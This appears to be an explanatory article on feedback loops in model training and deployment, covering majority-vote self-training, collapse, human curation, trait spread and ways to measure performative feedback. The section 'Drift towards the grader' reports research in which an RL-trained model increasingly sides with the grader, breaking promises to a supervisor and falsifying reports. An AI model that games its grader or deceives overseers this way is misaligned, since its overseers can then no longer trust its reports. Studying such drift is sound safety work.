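*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states that, for a single question, maximising a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is correct. This suggests a limit on how much voting can improve accuracy. Imagine 100 two-answer questions, 60 of which the model gets right with probability 0.6 and the other 40 with probability 0.4. Its average accuracy is 52%, and training on its own votes raises this to 60%, which is what a large vote would have scored at the start. *SeRL* (2025) presents this as the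 purpose of the method, since the trained model can then match the vote with a single answer.

### How a model can beat its first vote

Real models sometimes go further. In experiments by Zuo and colleagues, training a 7-billion-parameter model on its own votes raised its majority-vote accuracy from 66.4% to 85.2% on a set of 500 mathematics problems. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that this can happen because all questions share the same parameters, so training on one question changes the answers to others. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, less than 1% of the change in the model's output on a question came from training on that question itself.

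A wrong vote therefore does little harm unless many wrong votes push the model in the same direction. Suppose each of 256 questions pushes the model one unit in a useful direction, and 64 of them also have wrong votes that each add a stray push of ten units. If the stray pushes are unrelated, they add up as in a random walk, to about 10 × √64 = 80 units, compared with 256 useful units. If they all point the same way, they add up to 640 units.

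Wilson and colleagues compared the updates that different rewards produce on the same responses. For each reward, they measured the cosine between its average update and the one from correct grades. A cosine of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, and 0 means their directions are unrelated. Majority votes gave a cosine of about 1 on all five models. Reversing up to 30% of the correct grades at random also left the direction unchanged. But reversing 20% of the grades by a rule based on response length lowered the cosine to 0.29, and reversing 31% this way made the update point away from the correct one.

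Wu and colleagues got much smaller gains from votes. On the five mathematics contests they used to test revision, vote training raised average accuracy by 1.3, 2.3 and 1.2 points for the three sizes of Qwen3. Training on the model's own revisions raised it more. Each contest has only about 30 questions, so the model was trained repeatedly on the same wrong votes. Wilson and colleagues expect errors to accumulate under those conditions, which may partly explain the small gains.

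### When everything agrees

Vote training can also collapse, as it did in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*. Accuracy on test questions peaked and then fell sharply, just as the model's self-assigned reward jumped.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports an extreme case. After 846 steps of vote training on science questions, a 3-billion-parameter model answered 0 to unrelated problems. Asked how much sucrose a solution needed, it correctly worked out 68.4 grams and then gave 0 as its final answer. On a question about a spinning wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. The samples all received full reward because they agreed with each other.

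A constant answer is the extreme case of a shared error. The model can answer 0 to every question, so the pushes towards 0 add up across the batch. On a hard question, 0 can also start growing from a small share of the samples. If 0 gets 10% of the samples and thirty other answers get 3% each, S is 0.037, so the share of 0 rises and the shares of all the others fall.

The collapsed model is an attracting fixed point. Common reinforcement learning methods compare each response's reward with the average for the same question, so when all the samples agree, they provide no training signal. If the model occasionally gives another answer, that answer loses the vote and training makes it less likely.

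Wilson and colleagues found a drawback to the earlier remedy of using fixed votes from the starting model. Those votes were nearly as accurate as fresh ones, but the resulting update contained much less of what the model would have learned from an answer key. Fixing the labels prevents them from drifting towards a constant answer, but also from reflecting what the model has learned since.

### What an outside check changes

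Wilson and colleagues trained two copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on the same questions, one with votes and one with an answer key. After 20 steps, they tested both on 500 other problems. Single-answer accuracy rose by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 points with the key. The difference was larger when they took the majority of 64 answers, where accuracy rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with the key.

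Votes therefore did nearly as well at making the model give its best answer the first time, but they improved that best answer much less. Still, of the 66 hardest-level problems on which the starting model's majority answer was wrong, 13 had a correct majority answer after vote training, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce.

These were short runs with only two repeats per reward, and models in this family can improve even on rewards unrelated to correctness. The errors also accumulated slightly faster over nine steps than unrelated errors would. A close match between single updates doesn't guarantee that two long runs will end in the same place.

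Even a poor outside checker can improve a model that favors a wrong answer, which a vote can't do. Suppose the checker accepts right answers 60% of the time and wrong ones 40% of the time, and the next model learns from the accepted answers. Each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by 1.5, whatever the model currently prefers. Over three rounds, a model that starts out 40% right rises to 50%, 60% and 69%, whereas a vote between two answers would lower it to 35%, 28% and 20%.

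This works only if the checker treats all wrong answers alike. A program that only prints a test suite's expected outputs passes as reliably as a correct program, so training on the test results doesn't favor the correct one. A proof checker can rule out an invalid proof, but it can't verify that the stated theorem is the intended one.

### Confidence and self-written problems

Some self-rewarding models grade their answers by confidence instead of by vote. In a simple version, each round squares the probability of every answer and rescales the results to add up to 1. With two answers, a starting probability of 0.6 rises to 0.69 and then 0.84, while 0.4 falls to 0.31 and then 0.16, so the probabilities again move away from the midpoint of 0.5.

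Confidence is riskier than voting because it rewards the same kind of response on every question, so its errors can share a direction. After adjusting for length, Wilson and colleagues found cosines with the correct update of 0.94 to 0.97 on Qwen models, but only 0.76 to 0.79 on two instruction-tuned Llama models.

*SeRL* also has the model write its own problems before grading its answers by majority vote, so the current model influences the questions, the answers and the reward. Writing new problems can supply the variety that helps unrelated errors cancel, but the reward can also rise because the problems get easier, even if the model learns nothing. Suppose the model's answers agree 95% of the time on easy problems and 50% of the time on hard ones. Moving from an equal mix to 90% easy problems raises average agreement from 72.5% to 90.5%. Designers therefore have to make sure the training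 loop doesn't favour problems just because the model answers them consistently.

### Choosing among the model's outputs

Companies can also show people several outputs and train the next model on the ones they choose. The preferences then come from outside the model, but people can choose only from outputs the current model produced.

Zhao, Fu and Pham analyse this loop in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025). In each round, the model produces K candidates, and a curator picks one with probability proportional to a weight that grows exponentially with the candidate's reward plus random noise. The noise represents differences between people and inconsistency in a single person's choices. In an earlier analysis, Ferbach and colleagues assumed that all curators agreed and made no errors.

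Suppose K is 2, and good outputs have twice the weight of plain ones. If a is the share of good outputs, a pair contains two good ones with probability a² and one of each with probability 2a(1 − a). The curator picks the good one from a mixed pair two-thirds of the time, so the next share is

a² + (4/3)a(1 − a) = (4a − a²)/3

Starting from 10%, the share rises to 13%, then 17%, then 21%. The fixed point at 0 is unstable, with a slope of 4/3, and the one at 1 is stable, with a slope of 2/3. This kind of selection eventually leaves only the highest-scoring outputs that the starting model could produce. Replacing the curators with a reward model would have the same effect, even if the reward model scores the wrong things highly.

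The number of candidates can affect which style takes over. Suppose one style always gets a weight of 3, while another gets 1 nine times out of ten and 30 otherwise. With two candidates, curators pick the first style from about 68% of mixed pairs, so it takes over. With very many candidates, only the average weight matters, so the second style takes over with its average of 3.9, even though most people would prefer the first.

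Zhao and colleagues prove that without outside data the loop converges but is unstable to small changes in the reward. If two outputs have equal weight and each starts at 50%, they stay there. But if either one has 1% more weight, it eventually takes over completely. Even with very many candidates, the favoured output takes about 460 rounds to go from 50% to 99%, so the instability matters most in loops that run for a long time or have larger differences in reward.

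One remedy is to mix in data from a fixed *reference distribution*, such as real data or the starting model's outputs. With K candidates, the loop is a contraction if the reference share of the training data is above 1 − 1/K, which is half for two candidates and 90% for ten. One round of selection can make a rare output up to K times as common, because it has K chances to appear. Mixing multiplies this growth by the share of the data that isn't reference data, and a reference share above 1 − 1/K keeps the product below 1.

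Suppose 60% of the data is a reference with equal shares of the two outputs, and K is 2. The 1% advantage now moves the final share only from 50% to 50.08%. But the reference also limits improvement. If people always prefer good outputs to plain ones, and 10% of the reference is good, the loop settles at only 21% good outputs instead of 100%. A smaller share of reference data may also work, since the threshold is a worst-case guarantee. Zhao and colleagues prove convergence to a fixed point for an unlimited number of candidates, using a different method and additional assumptions.

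### Traits that spread without being rewarded

In curated training, the data depend on the model but the reward is fixed. The same is true of reinforcement learning with an unchanging answer key, test suite or reward model. A flaw in one of these graders makes the training target wrong, so taking smaller training steps won't correct it. In vote training, the reward also changes with the model, so a vote that favours the right answer early in training may favour a wrong one later.

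A fixed reward can nevertheless change habits that it never measures. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the *Price equation* from evolutionary biology. Let s be the amount of a trait in a response, and let ω be the factor by which one update multiplies that response's probability. If the score for each response stays fixed, the change in the average trait is

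ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

The covariance is positive if responses with more of the trait tend to become more likely.

Suppose a grader rewards correct answers and ignores flattery. One update multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 1.2 and that of each wrong answer by 0.8.

| Response | Share before | Share after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct and flattering | 30% | 36% |
| Correct and plain | 20% | 24% |
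| Wrong and flattering | 10% | 8% |
| Wrong and plain | 40% | 32% |

Flattery rises from 40% to 44% because it is more common among correct answers. If every update keeps this form, flattery rises to 60%, its share among the correct answers, and stops there. If it had been equally common among correct and wrong answers, it would have stayed at 40%.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and they varied how often the suggestion was right during training. The reward depended only on correctness. Over 100 updates, the running total from the equation closely matched the measured changes in how much wrong suggestions influenced the model's answers.

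The match confirms that sampling gave accurate estimates of the terms, but the equation is an identity and doesn't explain why an update favours a response. Computing ω also requires the next model's probabilities, so the equation can't predict a run in advance. When suggestions are usually right, following them is a shortcut that raises the reward, unlike flattery in the table.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, December 2026) presents the Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more common. The aim is to find the pressures that favour misaligned traits, so that developers can change the training instead of suppressing the resulting behaviour.

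### Drift towards the grader

Reinforcement learning might spread *reward-seeking*, a trait that means working out what the grader will reward and acting on it. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) explains how this differs from reward hacking. For example, a model that refuses to cheat on a coding test only because it expects the grader to catch it is reward-seeking but not reward hacking.

A grader that always rewards the intended behaviour can't distinguish a reward-seeking model from one that does what its developers want. Both get the same reward, so selection favours neither. But if the grader makes mistakes, the reward-seeker can exploit them. If reward-seeking starts in 1% of responses and each update multiplies its odds by 1.05, it reaches half of all responses after about 94 updates.

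*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. If 1,000 rewarded attempts are spread over ten kinds of task, a skill specific to one task is reinforced about 100 times. With 500 kinds of task, it is reinforced twice, while a strategy that works everywhere can still be reinforced 1,000 times. In the toy model, enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it is initially very rare. By the same argument, variety also favours useful general skills, such as careful reasoning.

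In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured reward-seeking at four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. At each stage, they trained copies of the model on invented documents about what different authorities wanted. One copy might learn that the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and users preferred double, while another learned the reverse. The difference in behaviour between the copies showed whose preference the model followed.

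The documents had to give the authorities conflicting preferences. If they describe only the grader's preference, a model that wants to help users may infer that users share it. The method usually identified the right authority in checks on models deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, although the model trained to please users still often sided with the grader.

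On average across 14 coding tests, o3 sided with the grader more often as training continued. This increase was clear on two of the four main tests and weaker or mixed on the other two. In conflicts between other authorities, o3's choices changed much less.

The researchers also used documents about honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish the task.

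| Stage of training | Broke promise when the grader wanted completion | Broke promise when the grader wanted honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The gap grew from 16 to 78 points, and the choice was often explicit in the late model's written reasoning. A second test, about falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern.

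Training that encouraged reward hacking strengthened the effect in other models. When the models chose between two ways of writing code, siding with the grader shifted behaviour by 33 points in an ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and by 86 points in a version trained to reward hack. The shift in Kimi K2.5 rose from 2 to 15 points.

The drift doesn't seem to happen in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in too many ways to tell why the results differed, so a developer can't assume from either result what another training run will do.

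## Measuring a running loop

The convergence tests depend on how strongly people respond to a model. Designers rarely know this before deployment, but they can measure it once the loop is running.

### Feedback strength from three versions

If the response is linear, three successive versions of a model are enough to estimate the feedback strength, as Hardt shows. Suppose successive versions give an item scores of 40, 52 and 58. The changes are 12 and 6, so their ratio is 0.5. Later changes of 3, 1.5, 0.75 and so on would add up to 6, so the loop is heading for 64. In general, if the first score is x, the first change is d and the ratio is b, the fixed point is

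x + d/(1 − b)

With scores of 40, 46 and 55, the changes are 6 and 9 and the ratio is 1.5, so the loop has no limit. The formula still gives 28, but this is a repelling fixed point, and the scores move away from it, from 12 above to 18 and then 27. A negative ratio means the loop overshoots. For example, scores of 40, 52 and 46 have a ratio of −0.5 and give a limit of 48.

The ratio b includes the effect of any damping the engineers use. If each round takes a step of size η towards the target, the feedback strength is 1 − (1 − b)/η. A ratio of 0.9 therefore means a feedback strength of 0.5 if η is 0.2, but −1 if η is 0.05. In the second case, switching to full retraining would make the scores swing back and forth forever.

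For a model with many predictions, Hardt multiplies each prediction's second change by its first, adds up the products, and divides by the sum of the squared first changes. This average is reliable only if the feedback is equally strong for every prediction. Suppose two videos have feedback strengths of 0.2 and 1.2. If their predictions first change by 10 and 1, they next change by 2 and 1.2. The combined ratio is 21.2/101, or about 0.21, even though the second video's prediction is diverging. Calculating a separate ratio for each video reveals the divergence.

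Separate ratios aren't enough when predictions affect each other. In the earlier example, each round turns a pair of parameters by a right angle and doubles its length, yet Hardt's combined ratio is 0. To measure such feedback, engineers need to observe changes in as many independent directions as there are parameters.

Small errors in the scores can also greatly change the estimated ratio and limit. If each of the scores 40, 52 and 58 could be off by one point, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.29 to 0.8, and the limit anywhere from about 59 to 91. Once the loop has settled, the scores change only because of errors. If these errors are independent, pooling many rounds gives a ratio of about −0.5 whatever the true feedback, because a score that is too high by chance usually follows a rise and precedes a fall. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves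 a central limit theorem that lets analysts calculate confidence intervals when predictions influence their own targets.

A curved response makes the ratio change from round to round. In the majority-vote example that starts at 0.6, the first ratio is about 1.4, which suggests divergence, although the loop settles at 1. Three rounds later the ratio is about 0.76, and the formula predicts an impossible accuracy of 1.2. For probabilities, calculating the ratio in log-odds can help. In the earlier example where log-odds go from 0 to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.95, the ratio stays at 1.5. The ratio calculated from the probabilities themselves falls from 1.46 to 0.85 within a few rounds, because probabilities can't rise above 1.

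Finally, the environment may be changing by itself. Scores of 40, 46 and 55 could come from a feedback strength of 1.5 or from a site with no feedback whose audience is growing, and it's impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

### Adding noise on purpose

An experiment can distinguish feedback from audience growth. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) adds small random noise to the predictions a system publishes. The noise is unrelated to anything else, so it can affect later predictions only through feedback. Suppose engineers flip a coin for each video and either add a minute to its published prediction or subtract one. This makes the two groups' published predictions differ by two minutes on average. If their next predictions differ by one minute on average, the feedback strength is 0.5. Audience growth raises both groups' predictions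 equally, so it doesn't affect the difference.

The standard error of the estimate is

natural variation / (size of the noise × √n)

Here n is the number of predictions, and natural variation is the standard deviation of the next prediction from all other causes. With 10,000 videos, a natural variation of 5 minutes and noise of half a minute, the standard error is 0.1. Much of the natural variation can be predicted from the current prediction. If subtracting this part reduces the variation to 2 minutes, the standard error falls to 0.04. Larger noise would also make the estimate more precise, but *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) points out that it makes the published predictions worse.

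Wager and colleagues extended the method to curved responses and responses that jump at a known point. They tested it on logs from a search engine's classifier, to which they added simulated feedback. The method recovered the general shape of the feedback, even though their rules for generating it broke the method's assumptions. It also worked in six simpler simulations, including one with no feedback. None of these tests measured feedback that arose naturally in a live system.

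The comparison can mislead when items compete. If the promoted videos take their extra viewers from the others, the gap between the groups overstates the effect of raising every prediction together.

### Restarts and disturbances

Even an accurate estimate of the slope near the current model doesn't show whether the loop could have ended somewhere else. To find out, engineers can run the loop from several initial models.

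Restarts also help when the environment is changing. If two runs face the same conditions, and feedback is weak enough for the starting model's influence to fade, the gap between the runs shrinks every round. Suppose one run has scores of 40, 50 and 60, and another has 60, 60 and 65. The first run's scores rise by 10 each round, so its changes have a ratio of 1, which suggests endless growth. But the gap between the runs halves each round, from 20 to 10 to 5, which gives the correct feedback strength of 0.5. On a real site, each run would need its own group of users, and the groups would have to be similar.

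A gap that closes slowly can be mistaken for a sign of two fixed points. If each round multiplies the gap by 0.99, 82% of it remains after 20 rounds, so engineers should check whether it is still shrinking. In pure self-training with unlimited samples, the gap never changes.

The starting models have to be varied enough to reach other basins. In the bank example, starts of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 all lead to the fixed point at 0.05, and only a start of 0.5 or more leads to the one at 0.99. If a basin contains 10% of the possible starting models, ten random starts will all miss it 35% of the time. It takes 29 starts to bring that below 5%.

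Unlike the three-version method, a disturbance test works on a loop that has stopped moving. Engineers change the settled model slightly, resume the loop and see whether the model returns to where it was. In the majority-vote example, a model that had settled at 0.5 would move further away, which would show that 0.5 is a repelling fixed point. The fraction of a small disturbance that remains after one round is an estimate of the slope.

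Larger disturbances show how wide the basin is. In the smooth version of the bank example, a forecast that has settled at 0.9 returns there after a push to 0.8, but a push to 0.55 sends it towards 0.1. This experiment is too dangerous to run on a real bank. Dangerous loops should be tested in simulation instead, though the results are only as good as the simulation's model of how people respond.

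The test has to track the whole model. In the rotating-pair example, whose fixed point is (0, 0), setting the first parameter to 1 starts the loop at (1, 0), and the next two rounds give (0, 2) and (−4, 0). After one round, a test that tracked only the first parameter would suggest that the loop had recovered, because that parameter is back at 0, even though the second is off by 2.

### New random seeds

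In any loop that trains on samples, chance alone can produce a trend. To check whether the trend is a real tendency of the loop, engineers can repeat the run with new random seeds and compare which outputs survive. Pure drift leaves different outputs in different runs, so if the same ones survive each time, that points to a bias in the model. A fall in diversity on every seed doesn't prove a bias, because every run eventually loses its diversity under drift too.

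Suppose a trait starts at 50% and engineers repeat the run 20 times. If only chance is at work, the trait should rise in about half of the runs, and it would rise in 17 or more only about 0.1% of the time. Seeing no failures in 20 runs is weaker evidence than it seems, because a failure that happens in 14% of runs still has a 5% chance of never appearing.

Which stages get a new seed also affects what a repeat tests. Engineers who keep the original first model, as Roe and colleagues did in some repeats, test whether the later rounds amplify that model's trait. Retraining the first model too tests the whole procedure. Seeds should differ between rounds and between prompts, since Liu and Han found that reusing one can itself cause a collapse.

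### Evidence the loop can't influence

A loop can pass all of these tests at a bad fixed point. If a model has learned to answer 0 to every question, its answers match its own votes, it returns to answering 0 after a small disturbance, and training may produce it from every seed. The model matches its target at any fixed point, so this match can't show whether the target is right. Checking the target requires evidence from outside the loop, such as an answer key that the training never uses.

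A medical example shows how convincing evidence from inside the loop can be. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer, then decides to limit it to patients with a good predicted chance of surviving six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse outlook, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond to it best.

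Suppose half of the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. With treatment, 70% of the first group and 50% of the second survive six months. Without treatment, survival in the second group falls to 30%. Doctors often judge such a model by its *AUC*, the probability that it ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, with ties counted as half. Withholding treatment from the second group raises the AUC from 0.60 to 0.70, because more of the patients with a poor forecast die.

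The same rise in AUC can also occur when patients' outcomes improve. If the hospital had previously treated nobody, giving radiotherapy to the patients with a good forecast would help them and widen the gap between the groups. One can't tell from the AUC whether the model did harm without also knowing who got treatment before. Comparing survival before and after the model was introduced would show whether it did harm, as long as nothing else had changed.

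Checking *calibration*, the match between predicted and actual rates, would at first reveal the change, since the model predicts 50% survival for patients who now survive 30% of the time. But retraining lowers the forecast to 30%, and the mismatch disappears. Engineers should therefore keep the original forecasts and compare them with later outcomes. A mismatch can also be a good sign, because a forecast becomes wrong when it leads doctors to save patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has changed no outcomes, so it was useless for deciding whom to treat.

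Withholding a treatment also removes the data that could show it has improved. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If a hospital never offers it to patients with a predicted survival below 10%, nobody will notice when better machines could save some of them. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, and separating out cases where doctors had no AI forecast or treated the patient despite a poor one. But those patients may differ from the rest, since a doctor who overrules a forecast probably has a reason.

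### Testing whether predictions change outcomes

Before a model is even deployed, engineers may want to know whether its predictions will change what happens. It is tempting to compare outcomes between people with high and low predictions, but any useful model would show a difference there. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, instead assign yes-or-no predictions at random and compare the outcomes of the two groups. If the outcome occurs at rates a and b, the number of cases needed in each group is about

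3.84 × (2(a + b) − (a + b)²) / (2(a − b)²)

If the true rates are 30% and 50%, an average result just reaches statistical significance at the usual 5% level with about 46 cases per group. If they are 30% and 32%, that takes about 4,100 per group. A test with these sample sizes would miss the difference about half the time. Detecting it four times out of five takes roughly twice as many cases.

Gower-Winter and Krempl tried the test on data from a Japanese fashion site that had placed recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. In the full data, position affected clicks on men's clothing but had no detectable effect for women's. In samples of 100,000, the test detected the men's effect only 52% of the time, because the effect was tiny and clicks were rare. On the women's data, the test was positive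 in less than 5% of samples. The test can also miss effects that cancel out, for example if a prediction helps one group and harms another.

Some effects are far easier to find than others. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) used a browser extension to randomly rearrange search results for more than 80 volunteers, who made about 57,000 searches. Moving Google's first result down one place cut its clicks by 42%.

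Other effects remain uncertain even with a lot of data, such as the jump in graduation at the cutoff in Wisconsin's schools, which Farina and Perdomo cite. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) used records of over 200,000 students and compared those just on either side of the cutoff. They estimated that a high-risk label raised on-time graduation by 5%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2% to 12%.

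Ordinary logs are often not enough to determine whether a forecast influences the outcome. Suppose a forecast always equals some feature x, and the outcome is always 2x. The forecast may have no influence, or the outcome may be half of x plus 1.5 times the forecast. Both explanations fit the data perfectly. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang prove in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* that this problem arises in general when the features fully determine the forecast. Random noise in the forecasts solves it, and a small amount was enough in their partly simulated tests on census data. Cutoffs can also help, as can a forecasting rule more complex than the relationship it predicts, but both require further assumptions. All of these methods require a record of the forecasts.

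Predictions can also change which cases arrive. If a lender approves a certain kind of applicant, more people of that kind may apply. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) detect this by dividing a feature's range into blocks and giving alternate blocks opposite predictions, regardless of the truth. After a set number of cases, they swap the predictions and check whether the mix of cases shifts in response.

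When simulated feedback was added to real records, the method almost always detected all but the weakest effects in two datasets. In a third, where only 0.17% of cases were fraudulent, it detected nothing. False alarms occurred in up to 20% of the runs without feedback, far above the test's 1% significance level. The method also requires giving some people deliberately wrong predictions, and it has to run before the loop settles, because the mix of cases stops changing at a stable point.

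Standard monitoring tools were worse at identifying feedback. A detector that raises an alarm when errors increase missed it in every scenario, because a self-fulfilling loop can make a model more accurate. A detector that tracks changes in the incoming data worked well when the deployed model was causing a shift, but it can't distinguish that shift from one with another cause.

The table matches each failure to a measurement that reveals it and one that can hide it.

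| Failure | Revealed by | Hidden by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Divergence | Ratio of successive changes for each prediction | One ratio averaged over all predictions |
| Cycling | Results against all earlier versions | Win rate against the previous version |
| Lost diversity | Frequency of rare outputs, compared with fresh data | Average quality of the outputs |
| Confident error | Accuracy on an answer key that training never uses | Agreement among the model's own answers |
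| Self-fulfilling forecast | Outcomes when forecasts are random or withheld | Accuracy and calibration on records made after deployment |
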